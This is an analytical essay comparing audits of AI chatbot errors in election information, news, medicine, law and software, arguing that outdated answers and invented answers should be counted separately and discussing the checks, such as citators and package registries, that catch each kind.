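In an early 2024 audit described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, most of the testers rated about half of the chatbots' answers as inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 told a tester that Californians could vote by text message, which no US state allows. PBS reports that in the same audit, four of five chatbots wrongly said that Nevada stopped registering voters weeks before Election Day. The state has allowed Election Day registration since 2019. The audit counted both errors in the same total, although the text-message answer was invented and the Nevada answer had presumably been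 correct until 2019.

### A separate code for outdated answers

De la Fuente and colleagues coded outdated answers as a separate category in their audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, published in September 2026. For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions, on subjects such as registration, postal voting and identification, and five adversarial ones. They consulted current and former election officials to make the ordinary questions realistic. In June 2026, they put every question to six models in English and Spanish, with web search enabled and no earlier conversation, and collected 2,400 answers, 400 per model.

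Before marking the ordinary questions, the researchers used official sources to write a full answer to each, including deadlines, exceptions and expected changes. A language model then flagged possible faults, and seven analysts assigned the codes. The table shows the results for the 900 English answers to ordinary questions.

| Code | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, specific and clear | A current answer that is complete for the question | 71% |
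| Ambiguous, hedging or incomplete | A correct core answer that could still lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline | 16% |
| Outdated | Dates from an earlier election or a recently changed law, presented as current | 6% |
| Verifiably inaccurate (not outdated) | An invented requirement, deadline, document or contact, a conditional outcome stated as automatic, or another contradiction of the reference answer | 6% |

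The last code includes both inventions and other mistakes. For example, when the researchers asked about an Ohio voter who had missed the deadline for changing her address, models often oversimplified a real rule by naming the wrong polling place or exaggerating what happens to a provisional ballot cast there. Several models also suggested that anyone may return another voter's ballot, which can be a crime in some states.

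Invented answers therefore made up at most about 6% of the English answers, so outdated answers were probably at least as common. This comparison applies only to these ten states, which the researchers chose partly because their election rules had recently changed or might soon change.

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave more than half of the outdated answers to the English questions. About 30 of its 150 answers (20%) were outdated, compared with about 54 of 900 (6%) across all six models. The other five averaged about 3%. DeepSeek treated the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 responses and gave 2024 election dates in 15. Some of its errors may therefore have come from a mistake about the year, which would affect many answers at once.

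GPT-5.5 had the highest share of accurate and complete answers in English, at 89%, and Muse Spark had the lowest, at 61%. For all models together, the share fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, while outdated and inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%. Almost two-thirds of the fall came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed.

### Two rules that had changed

The Arizona question was what happens if the signature on a mail ballot doesn't match and how long the voter has to fix it. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old limit of five business days instead of the current five calendar days. Election Day in 2026 was Tuesday 3 November, so the real deadline was Sunday 8 November. Under the old rule it would have been Tuesday 10 November, so a voter who relied on the outdated answer could have missed the deadline.

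The temporary law already applied to the 2024 election, so the models' training data probably included it, and they could also search for it.

In Pennsylvania, the outdated rule concerned the date that voters write on the outer envelope of a mail ballot. A 2025 court ruling established that a missing or incorrect date alone cannot disqualify an otherwise valid ballot. Each of the six models gave the outdated answer, that it can, in at least one of the two languages. Unlike the Arizona error, which could make a voter late, this one may persuade her that her vote is lost or lead her to replace a ballot that would have counted.

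The question that produced this error asked whether the state notifies voters of mistakes on their mail ballots and lets voters fix them, but it did not mention the date. Another question in the audit asked directly what happens if a voter forgets the date, and it is not among the four that de la Fuente and colleagues list as having the most outdated or inaccurate answers.

They found a similar pattern in Utah, which requires voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot but can use the signature if the digits are missing. When the question was about the digits, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this fallback. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the fallback. Phukan and colleagues found the same weakness with indirect requests about people who had died. Auditors who write one direct question for each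 changed rule will probably underestimate how often voters receive the old version.

### Was the current rule hard to find?

Based on the pattern of scores, De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that the models all lacked easily accessible, current data about Arizona. No model got more than 70% of its Arizona answers fully right, and the best and worst models were only 23 percentage points apart. Scores ranged from 30% to 83% in Ohio and from 27% to 87% in North Carolina, and the researchers attribute these wider gaps to differences between the models. When good and bad models do similarly poorly, the cause is probably something they all depend on.

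The numbers partly support this. Each model gave 30 ordinary answers per state, counting both languages. With so few, six equally good models would typically show a gap of around 20 points between the best and worst by chance. Chance alone could therefore explain the differences between the models' scores in Arizona, but not in Ohio or North Carolina.

But a shared weakness does not show what caused it. The signature question accounts for only two of each model's 30 answers, and even GPT-5.5 fell short on at least nine. Arizona's rules also have many conditions and exceptions, which could lower every model's score even if the current text were easy to find.

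The current deadline was also available through search. Seven of the 12 answers to the signature question contained outdated or inaccurate information. Five models each gave the old deadline at least once, so at least three of them must have given an answer in the other language that the analysts did not mark as outdated or inaccurate. Some of those answers may have left out the deadline, but Gemini avoided the error in both languages.

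More likely, the current rule was available but mixed in with older pages. This is especially likely with a temporary law, because the permanent rule remains in statute books and voter guides. Citing official sources did not prevent the error. GPT-5.5, not Gemini, gave the old deadline, even though government sites supplied 95% of GPT-5.5's citations for ordinary questions and only 38% of Gemini's. Despite this difference in sources, the two models had the highest accuracy across all the ordinary questions.

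Failure to search may explain other errors. Only a third of the ordinary answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The researchers think the model probably gave these uncited answers without looking anything up.

### Why the models refuted false claims so well

The adversarial questions assumed or hinted at something false or misleading. One was why Michigan is against cleaning its voter rolls, and another was whether a voting machine can flip a vote in Pennsylvania. The models refuted the claim in 91% of the 300 English answers and 89% of the Spanish ones, and affirmed it in only four English answers and seven Spanish ones.

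The 91% is not directly comparable with the 71% for ordinary questions, because a language model coded the adversarial answers, mainly by their stance on the false claim, and analysts checked a 5% sample. An answer that correctly defended ballot drop boxes but gave the deadline from the last election would have counted as a refutation. Even so, the contrast is large. The models went along with a false claim about 1% of the time, but gave outdated or inaccurate guidance in 12% of answers to ordinary English questions.

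De la Fuente and colleagues attribute the high refutation rate to extensive news coverage and fact-checking of past claims. The models did better on specific allegations about past elections than on vaguer worries. Five of the six failed to refute a question about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

This explanation also suggests why the same models struggled with ordinary questions. A careful 2021 article about the 2020 count is still correct and can help a model refute a false claim about that election, but an equally careful 2021 article about how to vote may now contain the wrong deadline. A model that relies on well-documented older sources will therefore tend to do well at refuting false claims about the 2020 election and badly at answering questions about how to vote.

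The researchers call their adversarial results an encouraging best case, because they tested famous controversies and asked each question only once. A user who argues with a chatbot over several turns might get it to give in, and a chatbot asked about a new local rumour would have no fact-checks to draw on.

### Why election audits disagree

States United found much lower error rates in two rounds of tests. In September and October 2025, it asked ChatGPT and Google AI how to register to vote in six states and when the primary and general elections would be. Google AI made verifiable errors in 6.9% of 216 responses, and ChatGPT in 8.2% of 281. In January and February 2026, States United asked a wider set of questions about three states and found no verifiable errors in 402 responses.

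The improvement may be real, but the second figure is less impressive than it looks. On about 2 February, Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links. All 79 responses that the researchers collected through one of their test accounts were lists of this kind, as were many of Google's other responses. A list of links contains no deadline or date to get wrong, so at least a fifth of the 402 responses could hardly have failed the accuracy test.

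The researchers also coded omissions separately from errors. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Arizona's race had at least nine candidates, and filing was still open. Every written answer about it from either system was incomplete. States United counts these lists as accurate because the people named were real candidates. But a list that was complete in December and lacks someone who declared in January is a staleness error if the chatbot presents it as the full field. An error rate of zero therefore did not mean that the answers were up to date. The 88.9% is not a staleness rate either, because some of the lists may never have been complete.

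Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's 2 November report on research by the Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers tested seven chatbots and search tools on voters' questions. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

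Claude gave wrong or outdated information about voting one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. For one congressional district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers did part of the work through its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from that interface and the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. In a different experiment, NPR reporters pressed chatbots to name candidates to vote for. OpenAI said that experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

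The table compares the audits.

| Audit | Answers collected | Subject | Wrong answers | Separate figure for outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | Registration and election dates | 6.9% (Google AI), 8.2% (ChatGPT) | No |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | Common voter questions, including candidates | 0% | No |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | General and state-specific voting rules | 12% (English), 18% (Spanish) | Yes, in English |
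| Study reported by NPR | October 2026 | Voting logistics | 13.9% | No |

The questions differ too much for these figures to show that chatbots improved over the winter and then got worse. The date of a general election is on thousands of current pages, while the deadline for fixing a signature in Arizona depends on a temporary exception to state law. An auditor can raise or lower the error rate by adjusting the share of questions about recently changed rules.

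The audits also differ in what they count as harmful. De la Fuente and colleagues treat all their outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% in English, as potentially misleading to voters. The researchers in the NPR report classify fewer than half of theirs that way. Their 13.9% and the 12% come from different questions, products and standards, so the similarity doesn't show that the audits agree.

How auditors access a chatbot may also affect the results. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards of the consumer apps. They tested Meta's model by hand through its chatbot, so its results are not strictly comparable with the rest. They also ran each prompt only once, and a second run could have changed individual answers. Claude made no errors in Search Engine World's July test of the default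 consumer products but was among the worst in the October study. Differences in the questions or in the type of access may explain that reversal.

Some headline figures are higher. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, cites a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides with error rates "as high as 48 percent", a maximum rather than an average. A long answer or a whole voter guide makes more claims than a short reply about a deadline, so it has more chances to include at least one mistake.

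### A dead pope and an invented quotation

The largest of these audits of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions from real audiences, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 of the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact.

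The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%.

Some of the accuracy problems were clearly staleness errors. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV had succeeded him before the test. In the last days of May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one broadcaster an answer that named Francis as the current pope. Copilot made this error even though the same answer included the date of his death. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general after both had left those posts.

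In other cases the assistant reported an old page correctly. When asked whether people should worry about bird flu, Copilot told the BBC that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) gives another example. Copilot told Canada's CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, accurately citing a CBC story from 2023, before Sweden joined in 2024.

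Other answers contained fabrications. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity attributed quotations to the Unite union and the city council that the journalists could not find in the sources it cited or anywhere else they looked. It also reworded a genuine quotation from the union's leader. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

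One Gemini answer had elements of both staleness and fabrication. Two broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, referring to two people who had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days. Gemini replied that this had not happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. The denial may have come from text written before the astronauts' delay, though the journalists could not see where it came from. The suggestion about the film would have been groundless even before the delay.

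The study has limits as evidence about staleness. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which ordinary users rarely add and which could have steered an assistant toward an old article. The assistants also ran on models that their developers have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such figures can change quickly. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% in its December 2024 test to 37% in this study, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. In its press release, EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

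### What a merged figure loses

De la Fuente and colleagues found both the outdated and the inaccurate answers with one up-to-date set of reference answers, as a defender of a single check would expect. Coding the two separately becomes useful afterwards, when a developer has to choose a repair. A newer source would correct Copilot's answer that NATO has 30 members, while comparing each quotation with the cited page would catch the ones Perplexity made up about Birmingham. The EBU's 20% accuracy figure includes both kinds of error, so it does not show which repair would remove more of them.

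A rate that combines different kinds of error can also make different systems look alike. All four assistants in the EBU study had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. But among answers with direct quotations, 20% of Gemini's and 4% of Copilot's had significant quotation problems. Because Gemini also quoted more often, these problems affected nearly 9% of all its answers and only about 1% of Copilot's. Most of Copilot's accuracy problems must therefore have been of another kind, but the overall rates don't show how many were outdated facts.

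Combining outdated and invented answers into one error rate also distorts comparisons over time. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 1,000 questions, 100 of them about rules that have recently changed. The chatbot gives the old rule in 40 of those answers and invents something in 20 of the others, so its error rate is 6%. Before the next election, legislatures change more rules, and 200 of the 1,000 questions now concern recent changes. If the chatbot still misses 40% of changes and again invents 20 answers, it makes 100 errors and its rate rises to 10%. Judged by the combined rate, the chatbot would seem to have become much worse, although only the law had changed. If the auditor recorded the two types of error separately and counted the questions about changed rules, they could see that the chatbot had stayed the same.

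If an audit publishes only a combined total for outdated and invented answers, nobody can separate the two later without going back to the answers. Coding them separately need not take much extra work. The EBU's toolkit already lists "fabricated facts" and "out-of-date information" as different failures, and Full Fact's benchmark scores timeliness apart from factuality. Journalists who have read an answer closely enough to call it inaccurate often know whether it was outdated or invented, as their comments on the pope and the Birmingham quotations show.

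The election audit's code for inaccurate answers would also need to be split. It covers both a made-up document requirement and an oversimplified account of Ohio's provisional ballots, so the audit gives a rate for outdated answers but only an upper limit for invented ones.

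## Audits in medicine, law and software

Medical societies replace guidelines, courts overrule decisions and software developers retire old functions, and all three professions keep dated records of these changes. An evaluator can use those records to check whether an AI's wrong answer was once right.

### Medical advice that a newer guideline replaced

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, come closest to measuring both errors on the same questions. They used a language model to link successive editions of clinical guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic. They turned differences between editions into 721 multiple-choice questions about the newer edition. The options were the newer recommendation, the older one, two plausible recommendations that matched neither edition, and "I don't know".

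| Model | Newer recommendation | Older recommendation | Matches neither edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% |

The remaining answers were "I don't know" or unusable. When GPT-5 picked a wrong recommendation, it picked the older one 84% of the time, compared with 64% for Llama and 55% for Gemma. If GPT-5 had chosen at random among the wrong recommendations, it would have picked the older one a third of the time. The stronger models made fewer errors of both kinds, but a larger share of their errors were outdated recommendations.

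The last column measures fabrication only roughly, because the models selected these options from a list instead of inventing them, and another medical society may once have recommended some of them. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

The models' accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, without a sharp drop at their training cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer advice appears less often in the training text because other authors have had less time to cite it.

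*Facts Fade Fast*, an earlier study by Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), seems to show a bigger problem. The researchers took their questions from Cochrane reviews, which pool the research on a medical question and are often updated. For example, one review examined whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The reviewers called for larger trials in 2011 and concluded in 2019 that the drugs may help, though perhaps only a little. The researchers found 512 questions whose verdict had changed and asked eight models whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers.

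However, a model guessing at random among the three possible verdicts would also give the outdated one about a third of the time, so the percentages are weak evidence that the models drew on the old reviews. The models' written explanations are better evidence, because many cited decade-old reviews. The researchers could also search the training text of one model, OLMo 2, and found that it mentioned older reviews more often than newer ones.

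Extra training on medical text did not solve the problem of outdated answers in either study. Two biomedical models gave the outdated verdict in about 37% of answers to the Cochrane questions, close to the average for the other six models. In the guideline test, MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma, chose the older recommendation slightly more often than an ordinary Gemma model of similar size.

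Like TriviaQA, a general medical exam may contain few questions that can reveal staleness. The researchers found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and the verdict had changed for a third of them. Another 12,122 questions had only one review, so fewer than 4% of all the questions had a recorded change in verdict.

### Invented medical references

The matching fabrication error is a reference to a study that does not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections, including the biomedical archive PubMed Central. Non-existent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use. A conservative estimate for 2025 is 146,932 across all four collections, which are not limited to medicine. For biomedical papers alone, the audit that Badalova and Mayr summarise found fabricated references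 in about one paper in 277 in early 2026.

That rate is about 0.4%, compared with 15% for GPT-5's superseded recommendations, but the two figures are weak evidence of which error chatbots make more often. The 15% is a share of direct answers to questions that researchers chose because the advice had changed. The 0.4% is a share of papers, some written without AI, that authors and in many cases reviewers and editors had a chance to correct. A fair comparison would require asking a chatbot the same medical questions, requesting references, and counting both errors in the unedited answers.

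The routine check for an invented reference is to look up its title in a database such as PubMed. Recognising the author's name is a poor substitute. Yin found that invented references disproportionately credit prominent scholars, so a reader may well know the supposed author. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the invented references.

### Using guideline editions and withdrawal dates

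To catch an outdated guideline, a reader has to find out which edition applied on the date in question. Suppose that a society published edition *i* on date *d*<sub>i</sub> and the next one on date *d*<sub>i+1</sub>, and that *w*<sub>i</sub> is the date, if any, when it withdrew edition *i*. For a question about date *t*, edition *i* applies if

*d*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *t* < min(*d*<sub>i+1</sub>, *w*<sub>i</sub>).

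An edition of a medical society's guidelines has no end date until the society replaces or withdraws it. For example, the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity has guidelines labelled 2018, 2022 and 2024, and its advice changed as new drugs became available. Going by those years, a doctor asking about treatment today needs the 2024 edition, while a researcher checking whether a patient received standard care in 2020 needs the 2018 edition.

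When Guan and colleagues asked models about the older editions by year, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the newer ones. For each year from 2000 to 2026, the researchers also asked GPT-5 whether it agreed with an old and a new recommendation. Its answers switched from one to the other at the right time in only about 4% of cases.

The rule is simple to apply once the editions are in order, but ordering them can take work because an old guideline cannot mention its successor and a new one may not mention every predecessor. Guan and colleagues first used a language model, which found an earlier edition for 2,920 guidelines. They raised the number to 3,411 by also searching PubMed's lists of similar articles. The 491 added guidelines either did not name an earlier edition or named one that the model had missed.

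A medical society may also leave a guideline in place after new trials have undermined it. The edition check then confirms what the society recommends, but not whether the treatment works.

Search tools did not reliably improve the model's accuracy. On questions about the newer guidelines, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one set of biomedical tools but fell to 76.6% with another. (The starting figure is higher than in the table, apparently because it excludes unusable answers and "I don't know".) In one failure that the researchers traced, the system retrieved the right guideline along with other pages, and the model still answered incorrectly. They attribute this mainly to conflicts between the documents. GPT-5.5 also gave up correct answers in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments with outdated documents, far more often in medicine than in law or software.

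### How an invented case enters the court database

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Two years later, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting similar decisions from around the world. Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

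Charlotin finds cases through tips, targeted searches and automated extraction. A case qualifies only if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the opposing party is normally not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions where AI use is alleged but unconfirmed. The court need not impose a penalty, and many entries record only a warning.

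An invented case appears in the database only if someone files it, someone notices, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. Like the counts in the AI Incident Database, the total is not an error rate. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

The number of cases seems to have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better models and tools, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

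Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin adds more decisions. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, subtracting them from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 at the end of December 2025. That would mean Charlotin has since added more than 200 older cases, and the recent quarters could grow in the same way.

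Outdated law is rare in Charlotin's database. Of 50 consecutive entries from 4 to 17 November 2025, 39 record fabricated material and two record reliance on repealed law. Of another 50 entries from 22 April to 6 May 2026, 42 record fabricated material and none record outdated law. Social Science Space also reports that fabricated citations were the most common type of error up to mid-December 2025, followed by misrepresented cases and false quotations.

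These counts do not show that AI tools seldom rely on outdated law. A non-existent case is a sign of AI use, and most entries in the database list the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Lawyers cited overruled cases long before chatbots existed, so a judge who finds one has little reason to suspect AI. The error may then lose the lawyer the argument without qualifying for the database.

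### Do models recognise an overruled case?

A US court overrules an earlier decision by declaring that it is no longer binding precedent. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), an early test of models' legal knowledge, asked models for the year in which a given case was overruled. It also asked this about cases that had never been overruled, so any year a model gave was invented. A question about whether a source is current can therefore lead a model to fabricate.

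Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can recognise an overruling when they have the text in front of them. They used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. For each pair they gave the model the full later opinion, typically about 17,600 words long, and asked three questions:

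- Which case or cases did this decision overrule?
- Did this decision overrule the earlier case?
- Did the earlier case overrule this decision?

The last question is a control, since a court cannot overrule a decision that does not exist yet.

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
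| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

The two best models failed in different ways when asked to confirm an overruling. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times, while GPT-5 gave that answer only three times but wrongly denied the overruling 55 times. A lawyer would probably look further after "unknown", but could rely on a firm denial and leave an overruled case in a brief.

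The mistakes in naming cases included omissions and inventions. Some models named only one of two overruled cases, and others picked a case that the opinion merely mentioned. When asked which case *Garland v. Washington* had overruled, Flash-Lite gave *Miles v. Graham*, which does not appear in the opinion. The citation dates also show that *Miles* was decided 11 years after *Garland*. Because *Miles* is a real case, checking only that the case exists would not catch the error.

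The test gives the model the decisive document, so it measures how well the model reads it, not how often a chatbot relies on an overruled case when someone asks an ordinary legal question. The correct answer to every confirmation question was also "true", so a model that called every precedent overruled would have scored 100% on those questions. The reversed question does not fix this problem, because a model can answer it from the dates alone. A fuller test would include pairs in which the later court discussed the earlier case but left it standing.

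Evidence about ordinary use is less exact. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test of AI-written briefs by the legal AI company Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that another court had set aside. The article gives no rate, so law lacks a pair of measured rates like the one from the medical guidelines.

Research tools built for lawyers do not eliminate outdated or invented answers. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested tools that retrieve documents from legal databases. One vendor was then advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the error rates from the published version of the study as 17% to 33%. Those figures combine different errors, including use of the outdated abortion standard from *Casey*, so they don't provide separate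 rates for outdated and invented answers. The tools have changed since then, but Charlotin's entries from April 2026 still include filings with fabricated cases where CoCounsel or a LexisNexis product is recorded as the tool.

### How a citator differs from a citation lookup

In law, an auditor can check whether a cited case exists by looking it up. CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, offers a program that matches the citations in a brief against more than 18 million in its records and flags those it cannot find. The program would have flagged the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*.

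A citator is a service that records how later courts have treated a case. Shepard's and KeyCite are the best-known American ones. According to WisBlawg's *Is It Still Good Law?* (2025), they show whether a case is good law, bad law or somewhere in between. Editors read each new decision, identify the earlier cases it discusses, decide how it affects each one, and label that case's record. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) notes that US courts issue thousands of decisions a day, so publishers employ large teams of lawyers for this work and charge high prices for the result.

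An AI answer that cites *Chevron v. NRDC* as current law is outdated, though the case is real. The 1984 decision established that courts should generally defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. According to Vaquill, which itself sells legal data, the case-law database CourtListener shows which opinions cite *Chevron* but has no editorial flag showing that *Loper Bright* overruled it.

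A citator also has to record how later courts treated a case, since they may overrule it, criticise it, or decide that it does not apply to different facts. Free Law Project (2025) sorts negative treatments by severity and separates a case's own appeals from what courts say about it in other cases. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court said that it was not calling into question earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*. A currency check that rejected all those decisions would therefore discard good law.

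AI may make citators cheaper, but the overruling test suggests they are hard to automate fully. One step in building a citator is naming the cases that a new opinion overrules, and the best model in that test got this fully right only 73% of the time. LawNext (2024) reports that the legal publisher vLex, after years of work on its own citator, concluded that high accuracy required human editors. Newer models would probably do better, but an editor needs to know how many overrulings a model misses and how often it flags a case that still stands.

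Text searches have become a less reliable way to check whether a cited case exists. When a judge condemns an invented case by name, a search for that name will then find the judge's genuine opinion. In a note at the start of the published decision in *Montgomery v. AFL-CIO*, from November 2025, the editor warns that the decision discusses citations that do not exist and says that any links to them have been removed. A lookup should therefore search for the cited case itself rather than for any document that contains its name.

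### Invented packages and names that still install

In software, the best-measured fabrication error is the invented package name. In Churilov's test of five models, invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions, with higher rates for Python (4.4% to 6.0%) than for JavaScript (1.7% to 2.9%).

The test reused about 40,000 programming questions from a study of models from 2023 and 2024. In that study, invented package names averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The newer commercial models have rates only slightly below the earlier commercial average, and the one newer open model, DeepSeek V3.2, has a similar rate to theirs. But one of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini, gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. Answers without code contain no package names, so they do not count in these rates.

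The routine check on package names is the package registry, the public catalogue from which programmers install packages. If a name is not listed, the installation fails. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to block invented names earlier, while the model is still writing. This could in principle eliminate invented package names, but it would let abandoned packages through.

A package name can also be wrong even though it exists. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) first looked up each name in PyPI, the Python registry, then ran the ones that existed through a classifier that used ten features of the name and its registry entry. Half of the names their system flagged as hallucinations were already in the registry as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so the lookup alone would have passed them.

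One of their examples, "pil", may be outdated rather than invented. Pillow replaced the Python Imaging Library, or PIL, as Python's standard image package. Programmers install Pillow under its new name, but their programs still load it under the old one. An assistant that tells a programmer to install "pil" could be repeating old instructions or confusing the two current names. The registry lookup cannot distinguish between these explanations.

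### What happens when outdated code runs

The matching staleness error is a call to a deprecated function, one that a library's developers have told programmers to stop using. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) found that all the models it tested suggested such calls when completing code. The surrounding code influenced how often they did so, which makes any single rate hard to interpret. An assistant working on a ten-year-old program may follow the program's old style, so a test with many such programs would give a higher rate than one with new projects.

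A deprecated function can work for years, unlike an invented one. The table compares two function names for adding rows to a dataset in pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The function `append` used to be a normal way to do this, and `add_rows` is an invented name.

| Version of pandas | `append` | `add_rows` |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (2021) | works | fails |
| 1.5 (2022) | works, with a warning | fails |
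| 2.0 (2023) | fails | fails |

Running the code exposes the invented function in every version of the library. It exposes the outdated one only when the installed version is new enough, and in version 1.5 the programmer has to read the warning. In languages such as Java, the compiler, which translates a program before it runs, can report both problems. It rejects a function that does not exist and warns about one the developers have marked as deprecated. Python normally detects a missing function only when the program reaches the line that calls it, so even a call to an invented function can go unnoticed in a rarely used part of a program.

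A version pin, an instruction to install one exact version of a library, can hide staleness. If a project pins pandas to version 1.3, an outdated call can still work without a warning. Pins stop library updates from breaking a program, but they also keep old versions in use.

Outdated software advice matters most when the old version has a security flaw. Suppose an assistant recommends version 2.3 of a library, which was the safe choice when the assistant's training text ended, but researchers have since found a serious flaw in it. The version still exists, so it installs successfully. To catch the problem, the programmer needs a vulnerability database such as OSV, which lists the versions that each known flaw affects. PyPI also lets developers "yank" a faulty release so that installers skip it, but a project that pins that exact version can still install it.

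Some outdated advice triggers no warning. Programmers once used a method called MD5 to protect stored passwords, but modern computers can test guesses against it far too quickly. MD5 is still available because it has harmless uses, such as checking whether a file has changed by accident. Compilers and registries therefore don't flag it, and a security scanner or a reviewer has to recognise that using it for passwords is out of date.

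### Whether the professions really use two checks

Medicine, law and software seem to support the case for separate checks, because each has ways to find out whether something exists and different ways to find out whether it still applies.

| Field | Does it exist? | Does it still apply? | What can pass both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Search for the reference in PubMed | Look for a newer edition or a withdrawal notice | A genuine, current study that does not support the claim |
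| Law | Citation lookup | Citator | A valid case that does not support the point |
| Software | Package registry or compiler | Deprecation notice or vulnerability database | A current function that does the wrong job |

A defender of ordinary fact-checking can reply that a good reference tool catches both invented and outdated answers. In Shepard's, a lawyer will find no record of an invented case and will see a warning on *Chevron*, which has been overruled. PubMed lists Cochrane reviews and can link an older review to its updated version. Software that installs packages can report when a package doesn't exist and, with the right settings, when one has a known flaw.

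The history of legal research also supports the defender, because the separate check that a cited case exists is partly a response to AI. American lawyers have used citators since the nineteenth century, when few people had any reason to invent a case. Looking up a citation in a citator also confirmed that the case existed, so the profession did not need a separate test. In 2024, the year after *Mata v. Avianca*, Free Law Project launched its tool for checking all the citations in a brief.

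A citator records how later courts have treated each case, so a complete and up-to-date one can expose invented cases as well as overruled ones. Even a perfect list of genuine cases can expose only the invented ones. An entry in such a list is complete once the court has published the decision, but a citator entry may need to change whenever another court discusses the case.

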